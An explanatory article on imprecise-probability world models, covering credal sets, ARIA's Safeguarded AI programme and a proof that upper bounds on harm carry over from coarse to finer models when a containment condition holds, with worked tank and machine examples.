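# Imprecise-Probability World Models and Whether Their Bounds Survive Coarse-Graining

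## What is an imprecise-probability world model?

An imprecise-probability world model is a mathematical description of how part of the world changes over time, in which the probabilities can be ranges or sets of distributions instead of single numbers. Researchers use such models when they want to prove a limit on some risk but don't know the exact probabilities. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) favours them in its Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks proofs that an AI system's chance of causing harm stays below a stated limit.

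Suppose engineers prove that the software running a chemical plant will cause an accident with probability at most p. The proof is about a model of the plant with perhaps a few thousand states. The real plant has pipes that corrode, valves that stick and more molecules than anyone could list. If the model leaves out something that matters, the probability of an accident can exceed p even though the proof is correct. Whether the bound holds in the plant depends on what the model's probabilities mean and on how the model simplifies the plant.

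A world model predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys the world models that machine-learning researchers build and warns that accurate prediction alone does not make them safe, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a model of a heated tank might predict well on nearly every day of the year but go wrong on the few days when the tank overheats.

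A state is everything the model records about the world at one moment. For the tank, the states might be "cool", "warm", "hot" and "ruptured". A transition probability is the chance of moving from one state to another in one time step, and a Markov chain is a model in which that chance depends only on the present state. Engineers can write a finite Markov chain as a table with one row for each state, then multiply the starting probabilities by the table once per time step to find the probability of each state at any later time. The controller is the rule, usually software, that chooses an action in each state, such as opening a cooling valve when the tank is warm. Once engineers fix the controller, the tank and controller together form a Markov chain. The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes count as harm and how probable they may be, such as "the probability of a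 rupture within a year is at most one in 10,000".

When the transition probabilities are known exactly, checking the specification is arithmetic. But Škulj (2025) points out in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* that exact probabilities are rare in practice, because experts give vague judgements, data are scarce, and parts of the system depend on each other in unknown ways. He therefore replaces each distribution in the ordinary Markov chain with a set of distributions, an approach that has been studied for several decades.

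### Credal sets and their expectations

A credal set is a closed and convex set of probability distributions, all regarded as possible. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a complete set of precise opinions.

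Let f be any quantity that depends on the outcome, such as a cost. Each distribution p in the credal set M gives f an expected value, the sum of p(x)·f(x) over all outcomes x. The lower and upper expectation of f are the smallest and largest of these values:

lower E(f) = min over p in M of Σ p(x)·f(x)

upper E(f) = max over p in M of Σ p(x)·f(x)

If f equals 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, its expected value is the probability of the event. The lower and upper limits on the expected value are then limits on that probability, and together they form an interval probability. In a safety proof, the upper limit on the probability of harm is usually the one that matters.

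Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, considers a football match that the home team can win, draw or lose. Someone makes three judgements: the team is at least as likely not to win as to win, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss. Many distributions satisfy all three judgements, and when plotted they fill a triangle. At the first corner, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2 and a loss is impossible. At the second, a win still has probability 1/2, while a draw and a loss have 1/4 each. At the third, all three results are equally likely.

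An expectation is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so its smallest and largest values over the triangle occur at corners, and calculating it at all three corners is enough to find both. The probability of a win runs from 1/3 to 1/2, that of a draw from 1/4 to 1/2, and that of a loss from 0 to 1/3. A bettor who receives one pound for a win and pays one pound for a draw has expected winnings of 0, 1/4 and 0 at the three corners. The lower expectation of the bet is therefore 0 and the upper expectation is 1/4.

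### What intervals leave out

A model can keep the three intervals and discard the triangle, because intervals take few numbers to store. Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, count 2n numbers for intervals on n outcomes, compared with 2ⁿ − 2 for a lower limit on every possible event. With twenty outcomes, that is 40 numbers instead of 1,048,574. The only requirement is that at least one distribution fits the intervals, which means the lower limits must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1.

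But intervals on single outcomes can describe a larger set than the one they came from. Destercke and his co-authors show that the intervals give the tightest set of interval form that contains the original. For the football match, the intervals admit two new corners. At one, a draw is more probable than a win, and at the other, a loss is more probable than a draw. Both distributions satisfy every interval but contradict the judgements used to derive the intervals.

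Both sets give the same limits for the probabilities of win, draw and loss, but they differ in expectations and conditional probabilities. The lower expectation of the bet is 0 with the triangle and −1/6 with the intervals. Given that the team did not lose, Walley finds that the lower probability of a win is 1/2 with the triangle and 2/5 with the intervals.

Safety calculations use many expectations, because the probability of harm several steps ahead is an average, over the possible next states, of the probability of harm from each. For example, let the three football results stand for three states that a tank may enter in the next hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of a later rupture is 0 from the first state, 0.6 from the second and 0.3 from the third.

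| First state | Second state | Third state | In the original triangle? | Probability of rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | yes | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | yes | 0.225 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | no | 0.35 |
| 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 | no | 0.25 |

The upper probability of a rupture is 0.30 with the triangle and 0.35 with the intervals. If the specification allows a probability of up to one in three, the tank passes with the triangle but fails with the intervals. The error is on the safe side because the worst case over more distributions is at least as bad, so any limit engineers prove from the intervals also holds for the triangle. But the limit is less sharp. This loss is called conservatism, the gap between a proved worst-case bound and the true probability.

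### Chance and Knightian uncertainty

The roll of a fair die is uncertain, but we know the probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called this kind of measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind people cannot measure. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty with no probability at all, which computer scientists call nondeterminism.

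*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) uses urns to distinguish chance from Knightian choice. A draw is chance if the urn's contents are known, and a Knightian choice if the person drawing doesn't know the mixture of balls and has no prior opinion about it. Each Knightian draw uses a fresh urn, so that nobody can work out the contents from repeated draws.

Most real problems contain some of each. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of red is exactly 1/3. The probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 minus that of blue. The credal set is the line segment from (1/3, 2/3, 0) to (1/3, 0, 2/3), with the colours in the order red, blue, yellow.

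If drawing a blue marble stands for an accident, the upper limit of 2/3 on its probability holds whichever urn is on the table. A Bayesian, who represents every uncertainty by a single distribution, may prefer to give blue and yellow 1/3 each, since nothing favours either colour. This is workable for betting, but it is a poor guarantee because 1/3 is an average over the urns that might have been on the table. The actual urn may hold sixty blue marbles, in which case the probability of an accident is 2/3.

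Ellsberg pointed out that many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution can justify both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Whether such choices are rational remains in dispute. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, for example, have suggested that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage, and a precise model can accommodate that suspicion. The dispute matters little for a safety proof, which needs a limit that holds for every urn consistent with the evidence.

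The credal set is the simplest way to represent Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) starts from it and adds structure from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents can learn and act when none of the hypotheses they can consider is exactly true.

### Where the idea comes from

John Maynard Keynes published his *Treatise on Probability* in 1921, the same year as Knight's book. In passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he argued that people often cannot put a number on a probability, and that for some pairs of probabilities it makes no sense to ask which is larger. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda traces the idea from Keynes through the mathematicians Bernard Koopman and Émile Borel and the philosophers Henry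 Kyburg and Isaac Levi, among others, to Peter Williams, who attempted a detailed theory in 1975. Peter Walley developed that theory much further in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which did the most to popularize the name "imprecise probabilities".

Walley defines a person's lower expectation for an uncertain payoff as the highest price at which they are willing to buy it, and their upper expectation as the lowest price at which they are willing to sell it. The person has an ordinary, precise expectation when the two are equal. Otherwise, they will neither buy nor sell at prices between the two.

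Robust statisticians came to use sets of distributions for a different reason. They worried that slight departures from an assumed model could invalidate a conclusion. O'Reilly's textbook section *Frequentist statistics with imprecise probabilities* describes their usual safeguard, which is to consider a neighbourhood of distributions close to the model and ask what holds for all of them. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) gives a standard example, the contamination model. This neighbourhood contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − δ to the assumed distribution and weight δ to any distribution. If the assumed distribution puts the chance of a failure at 1% and δ is 5%, the chance of a failure lies between 0.95% and 5.95%. The upper bound is almost six times the assumed chance, and such a large increase is typical for rare events.

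The two traditions use the same mathematics but interpret it differently. Destercke and colleagues stress that Walley did not assume that a true, precise distribution exists. A robust statistician usually does, and wants the set to contain it. The statistician's interpretation suits safety engineering better, because the plant does behave in some definite way and the engineer worries that the set does not include that behavior.

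### Coarse-graining

So far the sets have come from ignorance about an urn or a match. They can also come from simplification, as they do in the question about the chemical plant.

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed state space with a smaller one in which each coarse state stands for many fine states. For example, a litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, and a thermometer reduces them to one number, the temperature, which reflects their average energy of motion. A thermostat may go further and record only whole degrees. Its coarse state "20 degrees" then stands for every arrangement of molecules that gives a temperature from 20 up to 21. The set of fine states that one coarse state stands for is called a cell.

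Fine states in the same cell can have different futures. Suppose the heating is off and the room loses a tenth of a degree each minute. At 20.05 degrees, the room will drop into the 19-degree cell within the next minute, but at 20.95 it will stay in the 20-degree cell for another nine minutes. An ordinary Markov chain must assign a single probability to moving from "20" to "19" in the next minute. The natural choice is 1/10, which is correct if the temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere in the cell, but wrong if someone has just watched it fall from 21.

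An imprecise model can contain the full range of probabilities that the fine states produce. Here that range runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is true but vacuous, because it rules out no probability. Choosing different cells fixes this. If the thermostat records tenths of a degree, every fine state in a cell moves down by exactly one cell each minute, and the transition probability is exactly 1. In most physical systems, though, some spread remains inside every cell, and engineers who want their bound to hold in the plant must make the coarse model's sets wide enough to cover it.

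## Why does ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme want sets of probabilities?

ARIA's programme seeks guarantees that hold even in conditions nobody has tested, many of which have unknown probabilities. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, made the case for such guarantees in its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He starts with two common checks on an AI model before release. In an evaluation, testers give the model a finite list of questions and estimate how often it answers unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. Either check can uncover a problem, but finding none is weak evidence about the prompts nobody tried.

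### A guarantee for every condition

Dalrymple would prefer a proof about the whole system in the place where it will work. Let I be the family of plausible starting conditions, which may be infinite, and let a trajectory be the sequence of states the system passes through. The guarantee he wants has this form:

for every condition C in I: P(unsafe trajectory, starting from C) ≤ p

For the heated tank, C could specify the weather, the age of the valves and how full the tank is, and nobody has to say how probable each condition is.

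This is in effect a statement about a credal set. Each condition gives one distribution over trajectories, and the guarantee bounds the upper probability of harm over all of them. Adding mixtures of those distributions doesn't change the bound, because if harm has probability at most p under each distribution, it also has probability at most p under any weighted average of them. So a proof for each separate condition holds whatever probabilities are assigned to the conditions.

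In one sample specification, Dalrymple sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The case where the controller acts and the case where it does nothing use the same values for everything unknown, so a tank that an earthquake would have ruptured anyway does not count against the controller. Testers would need roughly 30,000 independent trials without harm to support such a limit with 95% confidence, and their result would cover only the mix of conditions they had sampled.

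The sample formula averages over a single distribution of the unknowns. Dalrymple's general form for the claims to be proved uses a range: if A is true at one time, the probability that B is true at a later time lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, whatever the value of some parameter θ.

Dalrymple calls the procedure for producing these proofs a "gatekeeper". AI models help experts to write the world model and the specification, and people audit both. Another AI model searches for a proof, and a simple program checks it. If the proof is valid, the system can go into use. The checker cannot catch an error in the world model, so a set of distributions that is too narrow would pass unless an auditor spotted it. Dalrymple also proposes monitoring the deployed system for data that do not fit the model.

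### Epistemic conservatism

Dalrymple thinks it is not cautious enough to put one distribution over all the conditions and prove a limit on the average risk, although that would be simpler. He explains why in an appendix to the thesis, under the heading "Epistemic conservatism". A probabilistic model is more cautious than a deterministic one, which predicts a single future, but it still needs a weight for every possibility. Some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, and they may not even have a natural measure of size, such as length or volume, that would define "equally likely".

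Suppose a full 200-litre tank is leaking at a constant rate, and we know only that the rate is between 10 and 20 litres a minute. The tank will be empty in 10 to 20 minutes. If all leak rates are equally likely, the probability that it empties within 13 minutes and 20 seconds is 1/2, because that time corresponds to a rate of 15 litres a minute, but if all emptying times are equally likely, the probability is 1/3. Both distributions are uniform, and nothing we know about the leak favours either.

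A set that contains every leak rate avoids the choice, but the probability of emptying within that time can then be anything from 0 to 1, so the bounds are vacuous. To prove something useful, engineers would have to show that the controller prevents harm at every leak rate, for example because it always switches off the heater within ten minutes.

Dalrymple returns to the problem in a footnote about the probability of an AI accident. He rejects giving "accident" and "no accident" equal probabilities on the grounds that this is the least informative choice, because it treats the two outcomes as interchangeable and he sees no reason to assume that they are. Instead, he takes the difference in value between outcomes as a distance and picks the distribution whose greatest distance from any other is as small as possible. This also gives 50%, which he uses in a simple game-theoretic model of whether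 rival developers will choose safer designs. So he accepts single probabilities in some cases, and objects only to treating them as given by the problem.

This argument correctly shows that the evidence may not determine a single distribution, in which case the proved limit depends on which one is chosen. It does not show that a Bayesian is unable to choose. Sets need judgement too, since someone has to decide that the leak cannot exceed 20 litres a minute, but they remove the need to weigh the possibilities within that limit.

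### Wing's classes of distributions

In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's April call for theory proposals, ARIA credits a related idea to the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. Wing asks in *Trustworthy AI* (2021) how methods for verifying ordinary software could apply to machine-learned models. A proof about ordinary software usually covers every input. For a machine-learned model, Wing suggests covering only the data distributions that real-world phenomena produce, since no useful property would hold for all distributions. Researchers must then specify the class of distributions for which a property should hold. For example, a recruiting tool should be fair to future groups of applicants that resemble the group in its training data, so researchers must define how similar the groups have to be.

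Wing also sees a circularity in specifying unseen data, because researchers must make assumptions about the data, and these may be the same ones they used to build the model. She suggests checking the specification separately with statistical tools, or starting with one small enough to inspect by hand and refining it as verification exposes problems.

Wing wrote mainly about the data a model receives, and ARIA extends the idea to the physical and computational systems around the model. A system description is meant to define a class of probabilistic models, and the AI system is correct if, for every model in the class, the probability of harmful outcomes stays within a limit set by society. ARIA asks for a modelling language that can combine chance, nondeterminism and partiality. Partiality means that a model may give no outcome, as when a computation never finishes. ARIA calls credal sets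 an "elegant baseline" for combining chance with nondeterminism.

### The candidate structures

In a footnote to the thesis, Dalrymple names three mathematical structures that could hold both kinds of uncertainty:

- Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, use convex sets of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, with the shortfall standing for runs that give no outcome.
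- Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, use much the same sets under the name "homogeneous ultracontributions", which they arrived at independently through work on AI safety.
- The convex powerset of distributions is the collection of all credal sets on the given outcomes, without any allowance for missing ones.

Each of these is a monad, which in programming-language theory is a structure with a fixed rule for chaining uncertain steps. Suppose a tank has an even chance of being warm or hot in an hour. From warm, the probability of a later rupture is between 0 and 0.02, and from hot it is between 0.01 and 0.04. The rule takes one distribution from each set, averages them with equal weight, and collects the averages from every possible choice. The probability of a rupture is then between 0.005 and 0.03. If the first step also has Knightian uncertainty, the rule does this for each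 distribution that step allows and pools the results.

The construction by Mio and colleagues also requires that whenever the set contains a distribution, it contains every version with any of the probabilities reduced. The set therefore includes the case in which every outcome has probability 0. The condition leaves the upper probability of harm unchanged but makes every lower probability 0. Such a set can support the claim that a rupture has probability at most 0.03, but not the claim that the tank delivers hot water with probability at least 0.99.

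The programme did not settle on either this construction or ultracontributions. Mio and colleagues allow only sets with finitely many corners, and each distribution covers finitely many outcomes. Dalrymple wants models with continuous quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and even infinitely many dimensions, so he asks whether a more general kind of set could unify the two approaches. With these structures, the order in which a program takes two independent steps can also change the result, a difficulty that participants raised at the programme's first workshop in December 2023.

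### Three relations between models

A world model for a power grid or a chemical plant is useful only if engineers know how it relates to more detailed models. ARIA's call for proposals lists three relations between models that the modelling language could let people state and verify.

Exact simulation means that one model can match every step of another with the same probabilities. When each model can match the other, computer scientists call the relation bisimulation. For example, a plant might have two identical pumps that fail independently at the same rate. A detailed model records which pumps are working, while a smaller one records only how many. If nothing else in the plant depends on which pumps are working, both models give the same probabilities for the number of working pumps, so any claim about that number that holds in one model also holds in the other.

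ARIA's second entry is coarse-graining, which it equates with sound abstraction. A sound abstraction is a coarse model that allows every behaviour of the finer system, as seen at the coarse level, and possibly others. If the finer model puts the probability of a rupture between 0.01 and 0.03, a sound coarse model might put it between 0 and 0.05. An upper limit of 0.05 proved on the coarse model then holds for the finer one without correction.

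Approximation requires only that the two models behave similarly, within a measured distance. ARIA suggests the Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance, which Mio and colleagues define in two stages. The first stage defines the Kantorovich distance between two distributions. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between outcomes, and each move is measured as the amount moved times the distance between the outcomes. The Kantorovich distance is the smallest possible total of these moves. The second stage defines the Hausdorff distance between two sets of distributions as the largest distance from any distribution in either set to the nearest one in the other set.

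Suppose there are only two outcomes, "rupture" and "no rupture", at distance 1 from each other. The Kantorovich distance between two distributions is then the difference between their probabilities of rupture. If that probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.03 in one model and from 0.02 to 0.05 in another, the lower ends differ by 0.01 and the upper ends by 0.02. The distance between the sets is the larger of these differences, 0.02. An engineer who has proved that the probability of rupture is at most 0.03 in the first model can therefore conclude that it is at most 0.05 in the second.

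The distance has to be small compared with the limit. If the limit is 10⁻⁴, an error of 0.02 is 200 times the limit. Containment has no such error term, which makes it attractive for rare harms, but it can lead to very wide ranges.

### From theory to cybersecurity

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory work and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects. Vanessa Kosoy leads one on learning-theoretic AI safety, and Sam Staton, whose urns appeared in the previous section, leads one on categorical probability. Filippo Bonchi is working on metrics, Fernando Rosas on world models with abstractions at several scales, and Alessandro Abate on the formal certification of AI agents. The projects share the aim of creating a language in which people can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system, which means writing models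 that include at least everything the real system can do.

Later in 2024, Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* relaxed the requirement for proof. It still includes proved upper limits on the probability of harm, but also allows estimates that are correct only in the long run, provided that an adversarial search looks for the worst way to settle the nondeterministic choices. This is weaker than proof because the search can miss the worst case, so the highest risk it finds is only a lower limit on the worst-case risk. The revision's criteria for early applications are that scientists already broadly understand the system and that small differences in its starting condition do not swamp the predictions. Both criteria favour systems whose sets of distributions can stay reasonably narrow.

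The programme changed direction in November 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought they would soon acquire many of the skills the programme had planned to develop in specialised models. ARIA cancelled that strand, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money to mathematical tools. It also widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. He has since become the programme's technical adviser, according to ARIA.

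Ammann, the programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Version 2.0 of the thesis gives a second reason for the change: a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann still wants one mathematical framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and still gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, as an example of a specification. But she describes imprecise models as something the programme hopes to reach, the last step in a progression "from deterministic to probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models".

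The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and there are earlier successes to build on. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Much of this work can be done without imprecise probabilities. For example, a proof that a firewall never forwards a forbidden message covers every message an attacker could send, so it needs nondeterminism but no probabilities. A verified firewall would therefore be a success for the tools but would leave the case for credal sets largely untested. Energy, transport and medical devices will be a harder test because they involve both chance and ignorance. Ammann plans to move into these areas as the tools mature, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

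## When does a bound proved on a coarse model hold for the finer one?

An upper limit on the probability of harm carries over from a coarse model to a finer one if the coarse model allows every single step the finer one can take. Engineers only have to check single steps, because a short proof then extends the result to longer periods.

Suppose the control panel of a machine shows only whether the machine is running or has failed. A running machine can be cool or warm, but the panel doesn't show which. Each hour the machine changes with these invented probabilities:

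| | Cool an hour later | Warm an hour later | Failed an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool now | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Warm now | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

In the fine model, a machine is cool, warm or failed, and a failed machine stays failed. The coarse model merges cool and warm into one cell, "running", and keeps "failed" separate. A cool machine fails within the hour with probability 0.01 and a warm one with probability 0.05, so the coarse model has to allow both probabilities for a running machine.

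### The containment condition

Let P(x, y) be the probability that the finer system moves from state x to state y in one step. Summing P(x, y) over the fine states y in a cell B gives P(x, B), the probability of moving from x into B. Each fine state x therefore has a distribution over the next cell. For the cool machine, this distribution assigns 0.99 to "running" and 0.01 to "failed".

The coarse model gives each cell A a credal set M(A) of distributions over the next cells. The containment condition is:

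for every cell A and every fine state x in A: the distribution that x induces belongs to M(A)

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) uses this condition to define a sound abstraction of a system with continuous states. It also requires every harmful fine state to lie in a cell labeled harmful in the coarse model, since otherwise the system could reach a harmful state while in a cell labeled safe.

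For the machine, the smallest credal set that meets the condition contains every distribution with a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.05. Wider sets, such as the interval from 0.01 to 0.06, also meet the condition but give a looser limit.

If the finer model is itself imprecise, every distribution it allows at x must induce a member of M(A). Engineers can therefore simplify a detailed model in stages. If containment holds at each stage, it also holds between the most detailed model and the simplest.

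### Why single steps are enough

Let f be a quantity that depends on the fine state, such as 1 for "failed" and 0 for anything else. Write uₙ(x) for the expected value of f after n steps from x. It satisfies:

u₀(x) = f(x)

uₙ₊₁(x) = Σ over y of P(x, y)·uₙ(y)

The coarse calculation starts with the largest value of f in each cell and takes the worst case at every step:

U₀(A) = max over x in A of f(x)

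Uₙ₊₁(A) = max over p in M(A) of Σ over B of p(B)·Uₙ(B)

The claim is that uₙ(x) ≤ Uₙ(A) for every fine state x in A and every n. It is true for n = 0, because no value in a cell exceeds the largest one. Now suppose it is true for some n, and take any x in A. Then:

uₙ₊₁(x) = Σ over y of P(x, y)·uₙ(y) ≤ Σ over B of P(x, B)·Uₙ(B) ≤ Uₙ₊₁(A)

The first inequality holds by monotonicity: the value of each fine state y is, by assumption, at most the value of its cell, and an average cannot fall when the numbers in it rise. The second follows from containment, because the distribution that x induces is in M(A) and its average therefore cannot exceed the maximum over M(A). The claim therefore holds for n + 1, and by induction for every number of steps.

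Since a failed machine stays failed, the probability that it is in the failed state after n hours equals the probability that it fails within n hours. For temporary harms, such as a brief spike in pressure, engineers can make these two probabilities equal by freezing both models when the harm occurs. Replacing every maximum with a minimum gives a lower limit instead of an upper one.

The proof uses only containment and monotonicity. It assumes nothing about how probable each fine state is within its cell or how similar the fine states are. Engineers do not need to know whether the machine starts cool or warm, because the limit holds for both and so for any mixture of them.

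If containment fails for one fine state x, the bound fails for some quantity after one step. M(A) is closed and convex, so a hyperplane separates it from any distribution outside it. This hyperplane gives a value for each cell such that the expected value after one step from x is higher than the upper expectation over M(A). Containment is therefore necessary as well as sufficient if the bounds must hold for every quantity.

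### The machine over ten hours

In the coarse model, the upper probability of failure within n hours is 1 − 0.95ⁿ and the lower probability is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The exact probabilities come from multiplying out the fine model hour by hour.

| Hours | Coarse lower limit | Exact, starting cool | Exact, starting warm | Coarse upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.094 | 0.162 | 0.226 |
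| 10 | 0.096 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.401 |

The bounds hold throughout, but they loosen over time. The upper bound is the value for a machine that stays warm for all ten hours, as if an imagined adversary picked the worst distribution in the set at every step. The real machine often cools down.

Suppose an engineer prefers a precise model. She switches on thousands of cool machines, finds that 1% fail in the first hour, and builds a coarse Markov chain in which a working machine fails with probability 0.01 every hour. The chain fits her data perfectly and gives a ten-hour failure probability of 0.096, but the correct figure is 0.202. If the specification allows at most 0.15, she can correctly prove that her model meets it even though the machine does not.

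A precise coarse chain can't be right for both starting states, whatever number it uses, because it gives one ten-hour failure probability for "running", while the true probability is 0.202 after a cool start and 0.263 after a warm one. The chance of failure in the next hour also depends on how long the machine has been running. Over the first three hours, it is 0.010, 0.018 and 0.022 after a cool start, and 0.050, 0.037 and 0.031 after a warm one. Both sequences approach 0.025. The panel readings therefore don't form a Markov chain, because "running" alone doesn't determine the chance of failure in the next hour. But each of these hourly probabilities is a weighted average of 0.01 and 0.05, so they all lie in the interval that the imprecise model uses.

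### When containment nearly holds

Engineers may get the range slightly wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for this case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system is proved safe in the model for n steps, then the real system is safe over those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The same reasoning works when the model allows some risk. Suppose that each induced distribution can be turned into some member of M(A) by moving at most ε of probability. At each step, the system then behaves as the model allows with probability at least 1 − ε, and engineers can assume that harm occurs otherwise. Over n steps, the upper limit on harm rises by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten steps and an ε of 0.001, the machine's limit rises from 0.401 to 0.411.

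The correction grows with the number of steps. If the model is wrong by one in a million each hour, the correction for a year of 8,760 hours is about 0.0087, which is 87 times a limit of one in 10,000. To keep the correction below that limit, the hourly error would have to be about one in 90 million.

### Why one distribution per cell is rarely enough

Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors define sound abstraction in a footnote. The fine dynamics f gives each fine state a distribution over the next fine states, the abstraction relation a links each fine state to one or more coarse states, and the coarse dynamics g gives each coarse state a distribution over the next coarse states. With a semicolon for "and then", the abstraction is sound if:

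f ; a ⪯ a ; g

The left-hand side is the result of taking one step in the fine model and then mapping to the coarse state. The right-hand side is the result of mapping to the coarse state first and then taking one step in the coarse model. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side includes every distribution over coarse states on the left-hand side.

If the cells don't overlap, each fine state has exactly one coarse state. The left-hand side is then the distribution that x induces, and the right-hand side is the single distribution that g gives to the cell of x. A set with one member can include another only if the two are equal, so every fine state in a cell must induce the same distribution over the next cells. A Markov chain with this property is lumpable, which means its coarse-grained version is also a Markov chain with exact probabilities.

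Lumpability is a strict requirement. The two identical pumps in the previous section satisfy it because only the number of working pumps matters. If one pump fails with probability 0.0100 and the other with probability 0.0101, the chain is no longer lumpable, because the chance that the last working pump fails depends on which pump it is. A coarse model that gives a set of probabilities can include both values.

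The footnote lets a fine state have several coarse states, so the right-hand side can contain several distributions. But the left-hand side also grows, since each result of a fine step can then have several coarse descriptions. Letting g give a set of distributions is simpler and turns the footnote's definition into the containment condition. It also fits the rest of the paper, which proposes sets of possible behaviours for people and other very complex parts of the world.

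A precise model can still give a correct upper limit if it never understates the risk. A coarse machine that always fails with probability 0.05 gives the same limit of 0.401 as the interval. But to build such a model, an engineer must know which fine state is worst, and that can change with the number of steps. Suppose a cracked machine fails within the first hour with probability 0.02 and otherwise never fails. A worn machine never fails in the first hour, but with probability 0.1 it becomes damaged, and half of all damaged machines fail an hour later. The cracked machine is more likely to fail within one hour (0.02 against 0), but the worn machine is more likely to fail within two (0.05 against 0.02). A set that contains both distributions gives the right maximum at each step, so the engineer doesn't have to work out the worst state beforehand.

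The footnote gives two other names for sound abstraction, "reverse simulation" and "oplax coalgebra morphism". Both terms belong to a general theory of transition systems, in which a simulation matches one system's steps with another's. *Quantitative Simulations by Matrices* (2018) distinguishes forward from backward simulations by the direction of the inclusion, and proves that if either kind exists, one system's behaviours include the other's. The footnote's condition is a backward simulation.

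For probabilistic systems, *Coalgebraic Infinite Traces and Kleisli Simulations* (2015) adds the condition that a backward simulation must be total, meaning that every state of the finer system has a counterpart in the coarser one. Without this condition, someone could leave the state "failed" out of the relation. The comparison would then ignore failures, and a coarse machine that never fails could pass as a sound abstraction of one that does.

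Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. Such a proof would have to show that the containment condition holds for every physical state in every cell, which may or may not be feasible.

### Interval specifications

Computer scientists were checking systems against sets of probabilities long before the work on AI safety. Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, wanted to specify properties such as the reliability of distributed computer systems. Their specification is like a Markov chain, except that each transition has a set of allowed probabilities. Designers can start with a loose specification and refine it, which means replacing it with a stricter one that allows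 nothing the original ruled out.

Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, restate Jonsson and Larsen's test for the case where every set is an interval. A finer chain satisfies the specification if its states can be matched with the specification's states so that their labels agree and, for each transition in the specification, the total probability of the corresponding fine transitions lies in that transition's interval. When each fine state has one counterpart, this is the containment condition with intervals as the credal sets.

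The finer chain can have a different structure from the specification. In one example from Bart and colleagues, two fine states share a counterpart, as cool and warm do in the machine. Another has two counterparts and divides its probability between them.

Jonsson and Larsen also consider a weaker criterion, under which one specification refines another if every process it describes is also described by the other. This is enough for a bound proved on the coarser specification to hold for the finer one, and they give a complete method for verifying it. Matching states step by step is a stricter criterion, but engineers can check it one state at a time.

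In Jonsson and Larsen's interpretation, the probabilities may take different values within their sets each time the system returns to a state. Later researchers often assumed instead that each probability has one fixed but unknown value. Bart and colleagues prove that, in a chain whose probabilities are given as intervals, both interpretations give the same largest and smallest probabilities of ever reaching a given state.

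### Adding a controller

The machine in the example runs by itself, but a safety proof usually concerns a system whose controller chooses actions. If the controller bases its choice only on the coarse state, engineers check containment separately for each action, and the induction works as before. If the controller can also see finer details, such as the exact temperature, M(A) has to cover every action it might take anywhere in the cell.

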